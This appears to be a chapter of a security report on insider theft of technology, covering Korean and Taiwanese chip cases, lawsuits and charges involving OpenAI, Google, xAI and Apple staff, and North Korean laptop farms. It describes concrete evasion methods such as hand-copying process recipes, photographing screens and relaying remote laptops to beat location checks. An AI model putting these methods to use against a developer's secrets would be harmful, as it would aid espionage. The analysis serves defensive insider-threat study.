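ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) started in the Chinese city of Hefei in 2016 with money from local governments and chip-design firms. It wanted to make DRAM at 18 nanometres, a process that Samsung had spent five years and 1.6 trillion won (about $1.08 billion) developing.

One of CXMT's first Korean recruits was a man the Korean press calls Jeon. He had joined Samsung from a technical high school in 1987 and spent 28 years there, in the later years working out what equipment a factory would need and what it would cost. An interpreter who worked for CXMT's chief technology officer approached him. CXMT offered Samsung engineers at least twice their old pay after tax, and guaranteed some of them up to 3 billion won (about $2 million), according to *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026), which relays reporting by the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo.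 Prosecutors say that three members of a later development team received between 1.5 billion and 3 billion won each over four to six years, or three to five times what Samsung had paid them.

A recruiter for CXMT looked for engineers who had run into trouble at Samsung and for retired experts who had gone into teaching, according to Diep Anh (2025) in *How a Samsung ex-employee smuggles $1B semiconductor technology to China*.

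CXMT was fairly open with the engineers about its offers, but it hid the hiring from Samsung. Some recruits joined on paper through a fertiliser company, and some travelled to Hefei by way of another city. Executives used the code name "Yellow Mountain" for Samsung. Jeon admitted in court that staff were told to assume that Samsung and South Korea's intelligence service were always nearby, and to send four heart symbols on WeChat if they were arrested or stopped at a border. This secrecy does not prove theft, because senior Samsung staff had agreed not to join competitors, which would have been reason enough to hide a job that involved no stolen secrets.

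### Twelve pages of notes

Making DRAM takes hundreds of steps in a fixed order, each on a particular machine with particular settings. Samsung records them in its Process Recipe Plan. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* reports, based on leaked court papers, that CXMT first tried to write its own plan and in August 2016 was relying on what its engineers remembered. The result had 536 steps and, by Jeon's account, was not very good.

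In September a Samsung process engineer called Park, who was about to leave for CXMT, copied the recipe by hand onto 12 pages of a notebook. Prosecutors say he thought Samsung would notice if he copied files or took photographs, and that he used a company notebook to avoid suspicion. Once he arrived, CXMT quickly completed a 615-step recipe, and the order of the steps hardly changed after that. In *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*, a report on Jeon's appeal, 이 (2026) also writes that the recipe grew from 536 steps to 615 after one new hire, but describes him as a specialist in ion implantation, the step that fires charged atoms into the silicon.

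There is much better evidence that CXMT asked for the notes than there is of any such request in Ding's case. Prosecutors say the company had a written plan, "Project Hefei", which called for obtaining Samsung's recipe by September 2016, hiring key engineers by October and starting production in August 2018. Park copied the notes in the month the plan set for obtaining the recipe. Jeon has also stated that CXMT's chief executive pressed the former Samsung engineers to bring the recipe. If the plan is genuine and prosecutors have read it correctly, CXMT recruited an insider to steal a specific document on a schedule.

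Jeon's own testimony needs more care because it changed on appeal. He denied everything throughout his first trial and got seven years. On appeal he apologised to Samsung and said he was "100%" sure that the recipe was Samsung's. He inferred this from CXMT's order of 1.5 trillion won of equipment in one go in 2018, because he thought nobody would take that risk without a recipe that was certain to work. The inference is reasonable, since he had costed factories for a living, but he also told the court that he knew nothing about 18-nanometre technology. His answers about memory also changed in a way that suited his position at each stage. At the first trial he said that engineers could reproduce such a recipe from memory, and on appeal he said that this was impossible.

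Most of the other defendants still say, as he once did, that they pooled their experience and did not know that anyone had brought in a stolen document. Prosecutors reply that CXMT's material matched Samsung's by 98.2 per cent. How they calculated that figure matters a good deal, since two competent teams making the same product would share many steps. Still, experienced engineers working from memory had produced a recipe with 79 fewer steps, which suggests that the notebook contained a lot that they could not supply themselves.

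### Sentences so far

In October 2026 the Seoul High Court cut Jeon's sentence to five years. It reasoned that he had gathered information on equipment spending but had not worked on development himself, and that he was helping the courts as a witness in other CXMT cases. Both sides had seven days to appeal to the Supreme Court.

Court proceedings against Kim, a former Samsung manager who was CXMT's first head of development, have taken longer and began with a different theft. He returned to South Korea in 2021 and the next year organised a project with a Chinese investor to build deposition equipment, which lays down films of material one layer of atoms at a time. Biz Hankook's *State secrets stacked away on a server bound for China* reports that his partners printed 1,120 drawings at their employer, the Korean equipment maker Eugene Technology, and loaded material onto a storage server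 in South Korea so that nobody would have to carry it through an airport. The person who bought and built the server later gave its contents to prosecutors. The files included a presentation with photographs of Samsung's DRAM recipe. Park, by then in China, complained to Jeon that Kim had taken the pictures after being told not to.

Kim was sentenced to seven years in prison at trial and six on appeal. In early 2026 the Supreme Court sent the case back, holding that passing secrets between accomplices is a separate crime from using them, according to Financial News' *Is Stealing Technology the End of It?* (2026). At the retrial, Kim was sentenced to six years and four months and fined 200 million won. The ruling makes it riskier to be hired as part of a team, because each exchange of secrets between colleagues can now be an offence.

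Prosecutors announced charges against ten more people in December 2025, five of them in custody. Heekyong Yang of Reuters also reported an allegation that CXMT had obtained SK hynix technology through a supplier. Park is still in China, and Interpol has issued a notice for him. The Chinese government reportedly knew about the notice and extended his visa anyway, which suggests that it is willing to shelter him. The extension is only weak evidence that any official helped recruit him nine years earlier.

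CXMT began mass production in 2023 and by the second quarter of 2026 had 10 per cent of the world DRAM market by revenue. Prosecutors estimate that the leak cost Samsung 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone. No one can say how CXMT would have done without the notebook. CXMT needed seven years and enormous investment to get from the notebook's 12 pages to volume production, and Yang reports that prosecutors believe it had to adjust and test the process for its own machines. The people it hired did that work, and at 3 billion won each, ten of them would have cost less than 2 per cent of Samsung's development budget.

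### A plant in Chengdu

Police in Seoul described a similar scheme in September 2024. Choi Jin-seog, a former executive at Samsung and then SK hynix, had set up a DRAM maker called Chengdu Gaozhen with backing from the city government of Chengdu. The police alleged that he hired former Samsung engineers and used Samsung's 20-nanometre process, and that the plant had made trial wafers by April 2022. They valued the technology at 4.3 trillion won. One former Samsung researcher, Oh, allegedly supplied process documents. An earlier case against Choi concerned plans for a copy of Samsung's plant in Xi'an.

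Later that year police said that a headhunter had offered engineers two or three times their salaries to join the Chengdu company. Police had trouble finding a suitable charge because the industrial technology law punishes people who move technology, which does not cover introducing an engineer to an employer. They turned instead to the law on licensing employment agencies. These are police allegations, but the law does have a gap, since a recruiter can assemble most of what a company needs without ever handling a document.

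The Chengdu project had closer ties to the Chinese state than most of the commercial cases in the United States did, because a city government helped finance it. That funding would show that the city wanted a chip industry and was ready to pay for one, but not that officials knew where the process came from.

### Employees who left with paper

A Chinese woman joined SK hynix in 2013 to analyse faulty chip designs and later dealt with corporate customers at its Chinese branch. In June 2022 she returned to South Korea and left SK hynix for Huawei, which had offered her a higher salary. Before she left, she printed about 4,000 pages on solving problems in chip manufacturing. Her first sentence was 18 months, according to The Korea Times (2024). In May 2025 an appeals court raised it to five years and added a fine of 30 million won, according to IANS's *Chinese ex-SK hynix worker sentenced to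 5 years in prison*. The judges stressed that the material counted as core national technology.

Neither account reports that Huawei asked for the pages. She may have printed them to do well in her new job, much as Ding seems to have copied Google's documents with future employers in mind.

Another SK hynix employee did use secrets to look for work. The employee, who worked at the company's office in China, printed or photographed documents about image sensors, the chips in phone cameras. Wang (2026), in *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*, reports that the employee leaked secrets to Chinese companies during a job search that included HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design unit. The Seoul High Court upheld an 18-month sentence in August 2026.

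In a third case, the employees sought out the buyer themselves. The Asia Business Daily's *Researchers Who Leaked Semiconductor Technology to China After Missing Promotion* describes a researcher who was passed over for promotion at a Korean company and pursued a joint venture with a Chinese firm. In June 2026 an appeals court sentenced him to two and a half years in prison and also imprisoned accomplices who had previously received probation.

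Suppliers' staff can be insiders too, as Huawei's engineers were at T-Mobile. In June 2025 South Korea's Supreme Court upheld an 18-month sentence for the vice-president of an SK hynix partner company, whose staff had leaked SK hynix technology to a Chinese competitor.

### TSMC and a Japanese customer

Taiwan's toughest sentences so far came in a case involving Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip-manufacturing equipment that supplies TSMC. The case involved no Chinese customer.

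Chen Li-ming worked on production yields at TSMC before joining Tokyo Electron's marketing department. From mid-2023 he contacted former colleagues. 凤凰网's *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026) says he met them in restaurants and private homes and had them log in to TSMC's systems remotely, and the screen was photographed with phones. He obtained more than ten documents this way on TSMC's 2-nanometre process, its most advanced. Prosecutors said he wanted to help Tokyo Electron improve its etching machines and win more of TSMC's orders. He also asked a current TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, for secrets about manufacturing at 14 nanometres and below.

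Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years and Chen Wei-chieh to six. Two other engineers, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, got three years and two years and did not appeal. The Supreme Court rejected the remaining appeals on 30 July 2026 (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026). A Tokyo Electron employee who admitted destroying evidence received a suspended ten-month sentence (謝, *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞*, 2026).

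In December 2025, prosecutors also charged Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese subsidiary with failing to prevent the theft, but they did not accuse the company of ordering it. The case depended on Taiwan's rule against taking listed secrets for use abroad, which applies regardless of who the customer is. Chen Li-ming's sentence is about ten times as long as Ding's, though his case involved far fewer documents.

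Chen Li-ming had lost his access, so he borrowed friends' access, as Sam Ogoe did for the foam maker CBMI in Houston. None of the reports mentions a payment. The photographs never passed through TSMC's network as files, but TSMC says it detected the unusual activity through routine monitoring.

In July 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors indicted four former TSMC employees, accusing them of stealing confidential technology to transfer it to China. Charlene Chen (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*, calls it Taiwan's first prosecution of that kind. James (2026), in *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*, reports that a former deputy manager allegedly copied 21 documents, and that the case grew out of an investigation into an espionage network linked to the Chinese military. The case has not yet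 been tried. If prosecutors prove the military link, it will be the clearest example in Taiwan or South Korea of a state service behind a theft of chip technology.

### Chinese employers with local names

Taiwan tries to stop some of this hiring before anyone steals secrets. A mainland Chinese company needs permission to do business on the island, and recruiting there without it is a crime, punishable since 2022 by up to three years in prison and a fine of NT$15 million. Mainland companies that want Taiwanese engineers therefore have an incentive to hide where they are from.

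In March 2021 prosecutors in New Taipei accused Bitmain, a Chinese designer of chips for mining cryptocurrency, of setting up two local companies that had hired more than a hundred engineers. In March 2025 Taiwan's Investigation Bureau said it was investigating 11 Chinese companies and had searched 34 places and questioned 90 people. The best known of the companies was SMIC, China's largest contract chip maker, whose shareholders include state funds. The bureau said SMIC had used a company registered in Samoa to open a Taiwanese subsidiary disguised as a foreign investment.

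An engineer in such an office could work for a Chinese company without moving, and perhaps without knowing who owned it. The arrangement is evidence that the employer wanted to hide, but not that the staff brought any secrets, because unlicensed recruitment is an offence even if they bring none.

### Micron, UMC and Fujian Jinhua

Taiwan and the United States both brought prosecutions over one group of engineers, with very different results. In 2015 Stephen Chen, who had run a Taiwanese subsidiary of the American memory maker Micron, joined United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese contract manufacturer. UMC then agreed to develop DRAM for Fujian Jinhua, a new state-owned company in mainland China, which would pay for the work. UMC had little recent experience of DRAM. Chen hired engineers from his old company, and one of them, Kenny Wang, brought more than 900 Micron files with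 him. Chen later became Jinhua's president.

Taiwanese investigators searched UMC in 2017. In June 2020 a court in Taichung convicted Wang and two other UMC employees, J.T. Ho and Rong Leh-tian, sentenced them to between four and a half and six and a half years in prison, and fined UMC NT$100 million. In January 2022, after UMC had settled with Micron, an appeals court acquitted Rong, gave the other two much shorter, suspended sentences, and cut UMC's fine to NT$20 million.

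American prosecutors charged UMC, Jinhua and three former Micron employees in 2018. Officials announcing the case presented it as part of a pattern of Chinese theft (Fortune, 2018). In October 2020 UMC pleaded guilty to one count of receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret, paid a $60 million fine and agreed to cooperate. In exchange, prosecutors dropped the economic espionage and conspiracy charges against it.

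Judge Maxine Chesney tried Jinhua without a jury and acquitted it in February 2024, finding that prosecutors had not proved their case. Jinhua had settled with Micron two months earlier.

Micron's files clearly reached UMC, but no court has found that UMC's state-owned customer conspired to take them. As in the Pangang case, a middleman stood between the customer and the theft. A state that wanted an AI developer's methods could use a contractor in a third country as its middleman.

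### How many cases there are

South Korea's police sent 179 technology-leak cases, involving 378 suspects, to prosecutors in 2025, up from 123 cases in 2024. Such a case does not necessarily end in a conviction. Only 33 of the 2025 cases involved a leak abroad. China was the destination in 18 of those (55 per cent), compared with 20 out of 27 (74 per cent) in 2024.

In 2025, China received more than half of the leaks that went abroad but only a tenth of all leaks, because most of the stolen technology stayed with Korean companies.

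Taiwan's best-known figure is the more than 100 investigations that its Investigation Bureau had opened by March 2025, after setting up a task force on illegal recruitment at the end of 2020. All of them concerned Chinese companies, because those are what the task force exists to investigate. The total covers suspected hiring without permission, so it is not a count of thefts and can't be added to the Korean figures.

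### Could a rival do this to an AI developer?

CXMT needed a list of the right people, enough money to multiply their salaries, and one person still at Samsung who would copy a document. It did not need agents trained in espionage. Hiring a group also gave CXMT people who could read the notes, notice what was missing and get the process running. Yanjun Xu had to borrow that kind of technical help from state-owned companies.

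Much of this would work for stealing algorithmic secrets. A recipe for training a large model is also a long sequence of choices and settings. A dozen handwritten pages could hold a good part of it, though not the model weights. Former colleagues who join the same rival can fill gaps in each other's knowledge, so ten researchers from one developer are probably more useful to it than ten from different developers.

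A buyer of AI secrets might even get results faster than CXMT, which had to order machines, build a factory and tune hundreds of physical steps. A company that already has enough computing power can try out a training method in days or weeks. But the 18-nanometre recipe was still worth having seven years after Park copied it, while an AI method may go out of date in months, so the buyer would have to keep hiring people from the developer or keep somebody inside it.

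The comparison with AI developers is weakest on money. CXMT was making offers to middle-aged specialists who had few other potential employers, some of whom had already left the industry, while leading AI researchers have rival offers at home. But CXMT's recruiter also looked for engineers who had run into trouble at Samsung, and an AI developer will have employees like that too.

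## Charges and lawsuits against employees of AI developers

Apart from Ding's trial, two criminal cases and three civil suits concern people who worked at an AI developer or were moving to one. At the stages shown in the table, none of these five cases has produced a finding that anyone stole a secret.

| Case | Kind | Main allegation | Stage and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Criminal charge | Secretly recording meetings | Not-guilty plea, November 2026; trial set for January 2027 |
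| Two former Google engineers and the husband of one | Criminal charge | Theft of phone-processor secrets | Indictment, February 2026 |
| xAI v. Xuechen Li | Civil claim | Copying files before a move to OpenAI | Temporary restraining order, September 2025 |
| xAI v. OpenAI | Civil claim | Hiring xAI's staff to get its secrets | Complaint dismissed with permission to amend, February 2026 |
| Apple v. OpenAI | Civil claim | Hiring Apple's staff to get its hardware secrets | Filed July 2026; OpenAI denies the claims |

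### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. It was wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of the television, and its contents were encrypted. On 9 October, FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025, and the company fired him the same day. The Justice Department announced the case on 13 October in a release, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) summarises that release.

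The complaint dates the installation to about 28 September. The room had no camera then, but cameras elsewhere in the offices had filmed Alfozan near it about six times that month, although he was not authorised to use the room, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI then put a camera in the room, which allegedly filmed him on 5 October entering and checking behind the television. The same day, security staff opened an unattended bag in another room and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder.

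Investigators also cite two sets of computer records. Before the recorder was installed, Alfozan had allegedly queried a productivity tool about the office layout, the company's calendars and where its leaders worked. Kanchwala (2026), in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*, describes prompts sent between 24 and 30 September from a chatbot account linked to his wife, about how to build a continuous recorder, listen live and encrypt a memory card. Some allegedly concerned the device that staff later found and included its MAC address, a unique hardware identifier. If so, the prompts are much stronger evidence than footage of a man in a corridor.

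Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, a wiretapping offence with a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. To convict him, they do not have to show that anyone in the room discussed a trade secret or that the recordings went to anyone. The complaint does not charge him with theft, although the US Attorney, Craig Missakian, said the arrest showed the government's efforts against people who seek to steal American technology.

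Alfozan pleaded not guilty to the single count on 6 November, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. His lawyer had earlier called the allegations "wholly out of character" (Forlini, 2026, *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*). The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

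Since the arrest, prosecutors have made broader allegations in arguments over bail. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), a summary of CNBC's reporting, says that, by their account, his own computer held hundreds of audio files, and that dozens of these had captured people meeting or talking at OpenAI over the course of September. Many of these recordings reportedly touched on what "may be trade secrets". Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026) reports that prosecutors also accuse him of uploading files to Dropbox and photographing confidential ones.

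According to the complaint, the recorder had been behind the television for about two days when staff found it, so it could hardly have captured a month of conversations from there. How those conversations were recorded is a question for the trial. Alfozan may have used another device, planted one earlier or recorded meetings he attended. The last possibility would matter legally, because federal wiretap law generally allows people to record conversations they take part in, though California's law is stricter.

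OpenAI said on 13 October that it had no indication at that time that Alfozan had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The company made this assessment itself, two weeks after it found the recorder and while the FBI was still investigating. The statement also doesn't cover algorithmic secrets, which matter most here. Executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, so someone listening could learn such secrets without opening a file.

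### What the filings say about Saudi Arabia

The complaint did not accuse Alfozan of spying or say what he wanted the recordings for. The first account of his Saudi contacts came in a memo that prosecutors filed on 18 October to keep him in jail.

ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) quotes the memo, which describes frequent WhatsApp messages between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026. The latest were on 5 October, the day the camera filmed Alfozan behind the television. The royal told him about a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and wanted him to join it. In May 2026 the royal wrote, "Saudi needs you more then the US!", and Alfozan answered "100", which prosecutors read as agreement. When the royal asked when he would leave OpenAI, Alfozan said he would stay until his stock vested.

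Alfozan also had a note called "Riyadh tasks", last edited on 13 September, which listed getting an apartment, a job for his wife and a Saudi passport for his son. He had a one-way ticket for 12 October, when his parental leave was to begin.

Prosecutors emphasize who paid for the family's travel. They say the Saudi government bought the original tickets for Alfozan's wife and baby son. After that flight was cancelled, a Saudi military official allegedly booked them on a one-way business-class flight to Qatar, and they left soon after the arrest. The defence replies that the official is the wife's brother-in-law, that she left because of a visa problem, and that she plans to come back.

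Then the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay all of his bail, whatever the amount. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse compared the offer to a "blank check" at a hearing on 19 October and kept him in custody. The offer is probably better evidence about the risk of flight than about the recorder. Saudi missions have helped other citizens jailed in the United States with bail, including some accused of crimes unrelated to intelligence.

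Prosecutors left the motive open. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) quotes them as writing that Alfozan's conduct was criminal whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. The business motive is plausible, since recordings of OpenAI's executives could be worth a lot to an investor and CNBC describes him as a venture partner in a Saudi venture capital firm. The firm also lists a member of the royal family as a partner, but CNBC does not report that anyone has accused that person of wrongdoing.

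A month later, there was no visible new evidence of a state role. Alfozan's lawyer, David Rizk, wrote in a motion for release that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that the motion wrongly assumed their investigation was complete. On 24 November, Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* quotes the judge as saying, "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now." Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California. He must put up $500,000 himself, and three longtime friends are guaranteeing the rest, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

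The filings allege Saudi government ties, including payment for his family's tickets, but the only charge does not accuse the government of directing him. To charge him as an unregistered foreign agent under § 951, the offence used in the Twitter case, prosecutors would have needed evidence that he had agreed to act under Saudi direction or control. Being friendly with a prince, or hoping to work for one, is not enough. Prosecutors have warned of "additional serious charges", and a judge's remark about bail does not prevent them from bringing any.

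If the messages are genuine, they show a well-connected foreigner repeatedly trying to hire an OpenAI engineer over an ordinary messaging app, which is lawful and requires no false identity. Alfozan's shares gave him a reason to stay, so he remained inside the company for months while planning a life in Riyadh. The messages could have begun before OpenAI hired him in July 2025, which would raise the possibility that someone placed him there, but the public allegations do not include that claim.

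### Google's phone processors

In February 2026 a federal grand jury in California indicted Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor Ghandali and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi, all Iranian nationals. The sisters had been engineers at Google, and Khosravi worked at a company that designs phone processors. They are charged with conspiracy to steal trade secrets, theft or attempted theft of trade secrets, and obstruction of justice. The secrets included information on processor security and cryptography. These subjects have little to do with training AI models, but the sisters worked at one of the largest AI developers and faced the same kinds of controls as many of its other engineers.

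The indictment alleges that Samaneh Ghandali sent hundreds of Google's files to an outside messaging platform, in channels named after the three defendants. Google's security systems detected the activity, and the company cut off her access in August 2023. She signed a statement saying that she had not shared confidential information outside Google. The couple then allegedly photographed screens instead of transferring files. In December 2023, Google closed its first inquiry into Ding after he also signed a statement.

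Samaneh Ghandali allegedly took about two dozen photographs of her husband's work screen in December 2023, the night before the couple travelled to Iran. Prosecutors say the photographs were opened on one of her devices while the couple were there.

The claim that the secrets went to Iran rests on an allegation that the couple took them there and looked at them, not that they gave them to anyone. When it announced the charges, the Justice Department named no Iranian agency, company or person as a recipient, and it charged ordinary trade-secret theft instead of economic espionage. It also alleged that files had ended up on work devices from the defendants' other employers, which would fit people taking useful material from one job to the next. There may still have been an Iranian customer, and prosecutors may know more than they put in the indictment. But a court could convict all three defendants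 without deciding whether such a customer existed.

### xAI's suits against Xuechen Li and OpenAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued one of its early engineers, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. It alleged that Li had sold about $7 million of xAI shares, accepted a job at OpenAI and copied confidential files to a personal system shortly before resigning. It said that the files could save a competitor years of engineering, and that Li had admitted taking them at a meeting with the company's lawyers.

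In early September Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary restraining order that kept Li from working on generative AI for OpenAI while xAI tried to recover its material. Judges grant such orders quickly and on a partial record, after considering whether the plaintiff is likely to win and what harm waiting might cause. The order does not establish that Li stole anything, and even if Li admitted taking the files, that would not show whether OpenAI had asked for them.

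xAI tried to answer that question with a second suit, filed the same month, against OpenAI itself. It claimed that OpenAI was hiring xAI's employees to get its source code and its methods for building data centres quickly. Besides Li, it pointed to another engineer, who had allegedly copied source code, and to a senior finance executive. OpenAI denied having any interest in other laboratories' secrets and called the case part of a campaign of harassment by Musk.

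Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to revise and refile it. At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a valid claim. Lin found that xAI's would not, because they were mostly about what departing employees had done. The complaint did not adequately allege that OpenAI had told them to take anything or had used what they took.

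Her ruling therefore did not clear the employees or find that OpenAI had behaved properly. It depended on whether the new employer had been shown to have sought the secrets, which several of the criminal cases also left unestablished. Rongshu wanted Ding's knowledge and Uber wanted Levandowski's, but neither case established that the company had asked for the files. An employer that wants secrets has good reason to let candidates infer what would be welcome, so from outside it may look much the same as an employer that doesn't want them.

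### Apple's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, Apple sued former employees who had moved to OpenAI, but it also blames OpenAI directly for the requests to bring components and the security checklist. Those would be the recruiter's own acts, which xAI did not allege in its first complaint, so Apple's case does not depend only on inferring a plan from the number of people hired.

OpenAI told the federal court in San Jose that Apple had failed to show that its former employees stole any confidential information. OpenAI called the dispute "a mess of Apple's own making", according to a Reuters report that Asharq Al-Awsat published as *OpenAI Says Apple Has Only Itself to Blame in Trade-Secret Fight*.

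The secrets at issue concern hardware, since OpenAI is developing its own devices. An interviewer can learn a lot from a physical part, and the candidate can hand it over without using a computer network. A candidate can reveal algorithmic secrets in an interview even more easily, because researchers want to explain their best work and a skilled interviewer can ask why an experiment failed without asking for a document.

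### What the pleadings are good for

Complaints in civil suits are weak evidence of theft. The plaintiff's lawyers choose what goes into them, and the plaintiff may gain from suing even if it loses, because a suit can discourage other employees from leaving, distract a rival and force it to hand over internal documents. xAI and OpenAI have an additional reason to distrust each other's account, since Musk helped found OpenAI and has fought it in court over other matters. Outsiders may also struggle to judge how valuable the files a company says it lost were, because the company will not publish them.

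The same pleadings are better evidence about employees' moves between companies, because the two sides often agree on those facts. OpenAI does not need to deny hiring engineers from xAI or Apple, because it argues that hiring them was lawful. Apple's count of more than 400 hires is fairly easy to check against personnel records.

California law makes it easier for engineers to move between AI developers. The state does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so an engineer can leave one developer and start at another a few days later. Samsung, by contrast, could make senior staff promise not to work for a rival. A Californian company that wants to stop a departing engineer usually has to identify something the engineer took, which may be one reason these disputes focus on downloads.

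When researchers move between AI developers, they spread secrets, which makes those secrets easier for a state to obtain by recruiting an insider. If researchers have carried a training method from one developer to three others, the state can look for a willing employee at any of the four, including the one with the weakest security. But free movement may also reduce the value of espionage, since a company that can lawfully hire the person who designed a method has less need to steal a description of it. Chinese and Gulf companies can do this too, as long as enough of those people are willing to move.

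### No known prosecution over stolen frontier weights

As of 5 December 2026, no insider in the prosecutions discussed here has been accused of taking the weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). The seven categories of secrets in Ding's case did not include weights. The charge against Alfozan is about recorded speech, and the Google indictment is about phone processors. The xAI suits allege theft of source code and other confidential material, but they are civil claims, and their public versions do not describe a copied frontier model. A sealed case, or an obscure one in another country, could still involve stolen weights.

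Weights have also leaked after developers shared them with outsiders. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA models, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 the weights of an older model from the French developer Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an over-enthusiastic employee of an early customer had leaked them. That person was an insider in the broad sense of having authorised access. Neither leak led to a publicly known prosecution. Because both developers had already shared the files, the leaks are weak evidence of how hard it would be to take weights that a company keeps on its own guarded servers.

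The absence of a prosecution for stealing model weights offers limited reassurance, because such a theft might never reach court. Somebody has to notice it, the company has to tell the authorities, and prosecutors have to decide that a public case is worth bringing. OpenAI did not publicly disclose a 2023 intrusion into an internal discussion forum, which The New York Times revealed the following year. The intruder came from outside and reportedly did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, but the company could also choose not to disclose a theft by an insider. If a foreign intelligence service were involved, the government might also prefer to watch the insider or protect its source rather than prosecute.

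Prosecutors also need time to bring charges. They charged Ding in March 2024, almost two years after his first known uploads in May 2022. The Samsung notebook dates from 2016, and Korean courts are still handling the resulting cases. Few models were valuable enough to attract a state until a few years ago, so a theft in 2025 might well not have led to a public charge yet.

The lack of public charges for stealing frontier weights is only weak evidence that no insider has taken them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that insiders had taken weights three times and that each theft had a one-in-five chance of leading to a public charge by now. The chance of seeing no charge would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. If each theft had a four-in-five chance of leading to a charge, the chance of seeing none would be under 1 per cent. Nobody outside the companies and the intelligence services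 has good grounds for assuming the higher rate, and Google's experience with Ding's documents is a reason to lean towards the lower one.

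## Workers placed under false identities

All the employees discussed so far got their jobs under their own names, and nobody has proved that a foreign state placed any of them, including the engineer arrested at OpenAI. North Korea, however, has placed many people in Western companies. Its IT workers apply for remote jobs under false names, and most of their wages go to their government, which sanctions have cut off from ordinary finance.

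### How the scheme works

The worker, who is often in China or Russia, first needs an American identity. Some of these identities are invented and many are stolen. Steve Schmidt, Amazon's chief security officer, says the North Koreans increasingly buy the identities of real Americans with legitimate backgrounds (Kell, 2025, *How Amazon’s CSO defends against efforts by North Korean IT workers*). The worker applies for remote jobs under that name and interviews by video, or pays somebody else to do it. If the employer wants a drug test, an American helper takes it.

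The employer then sends a laptop to an American address. A helper there keeps it on and connected to the internet, often alongside dozens of others in what investigators call a laptop farm. The worker controls the laptop from abroad, using remote-access software or a device that relays the keyboard, screen and mouse. The employer's security staff see the company's own machine logging in from a house in Arizona, so a check for impossible locations, like the one that should have caught Ding's borrowed badge, would find nothing wrong.

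The salary goes to an account that the helper or a shell company controls. The helper keeps a share and sends the rest abroad.

### The American cases

Christina Chapman ran a laptop farm at her home in Litchfield Park, Arizona. She helped North Korean workers get jobs at 309 American companies, including a car maker, an aerospace manufacturer and a Silicon Valley technology company. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) puts the proceeds at more than $17 million and the number of stolen identities at 68. Agents searched the house in October 2023 and took more than 90 laptops. Chapman had labelled each with the employer and identity it was used for. She had shipped another 49 devices abroad, some to a Chinese city on the North Korean border.

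| Defendants | Employers | Money earned | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christina Chapman | 309 in the US, 2 abroad | More than $17 million | 102 months in prison, July 2025 |
| Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang | More than 100 | More than $5 million | 108 and 92 months in prison, April 2026 |
| Five helpers in three separate cases | More than 136 | More than $2.2 million | Guilty pleas, November 2025 |
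| Michael Bostelle, Juan Pena Carrillo and others | More than 70 | About $3 million | Indictment announced October 2026 |

Chapman's sentence is more than eight times as long as Ding's, although nobody accused her of taking a secret.

Kejia Wang managed at least five other helpers, who kept hundreds of companies' computers in their homes. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* reports that the American side of the operation received nearly $700,000 in all. Three other helpers, who pleaded guilty in Georgia, received much less. They had lent their identities and hosted laptops, and two had taken drug tests for the workers. One of the three, Alexander Travis, was a serving soldier and made at least $51,397. The other two made $3,450 and $4,500, according to the Justice Department. Together the three received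 less than 5 per cent of the $1.28 million that employers paid out.

When a worker is placed under a false identity, the target company pays the worker's salary and, indirectly, the helper's cut, whereas Sinovel and the Saudi prince's adviser had to find the money to pay their insiders.

But the jobs were mostly minor. The money averaged about $55,000 per company in Chapman's case, $50,000 in the Wangs' and $16,000 across the five guilty pleas. A full-time American software engineer usually earns more than that in a year, so many of the placements were probably short or part-time. A contractor who stays only a few months is unlikely to be trusted with much.

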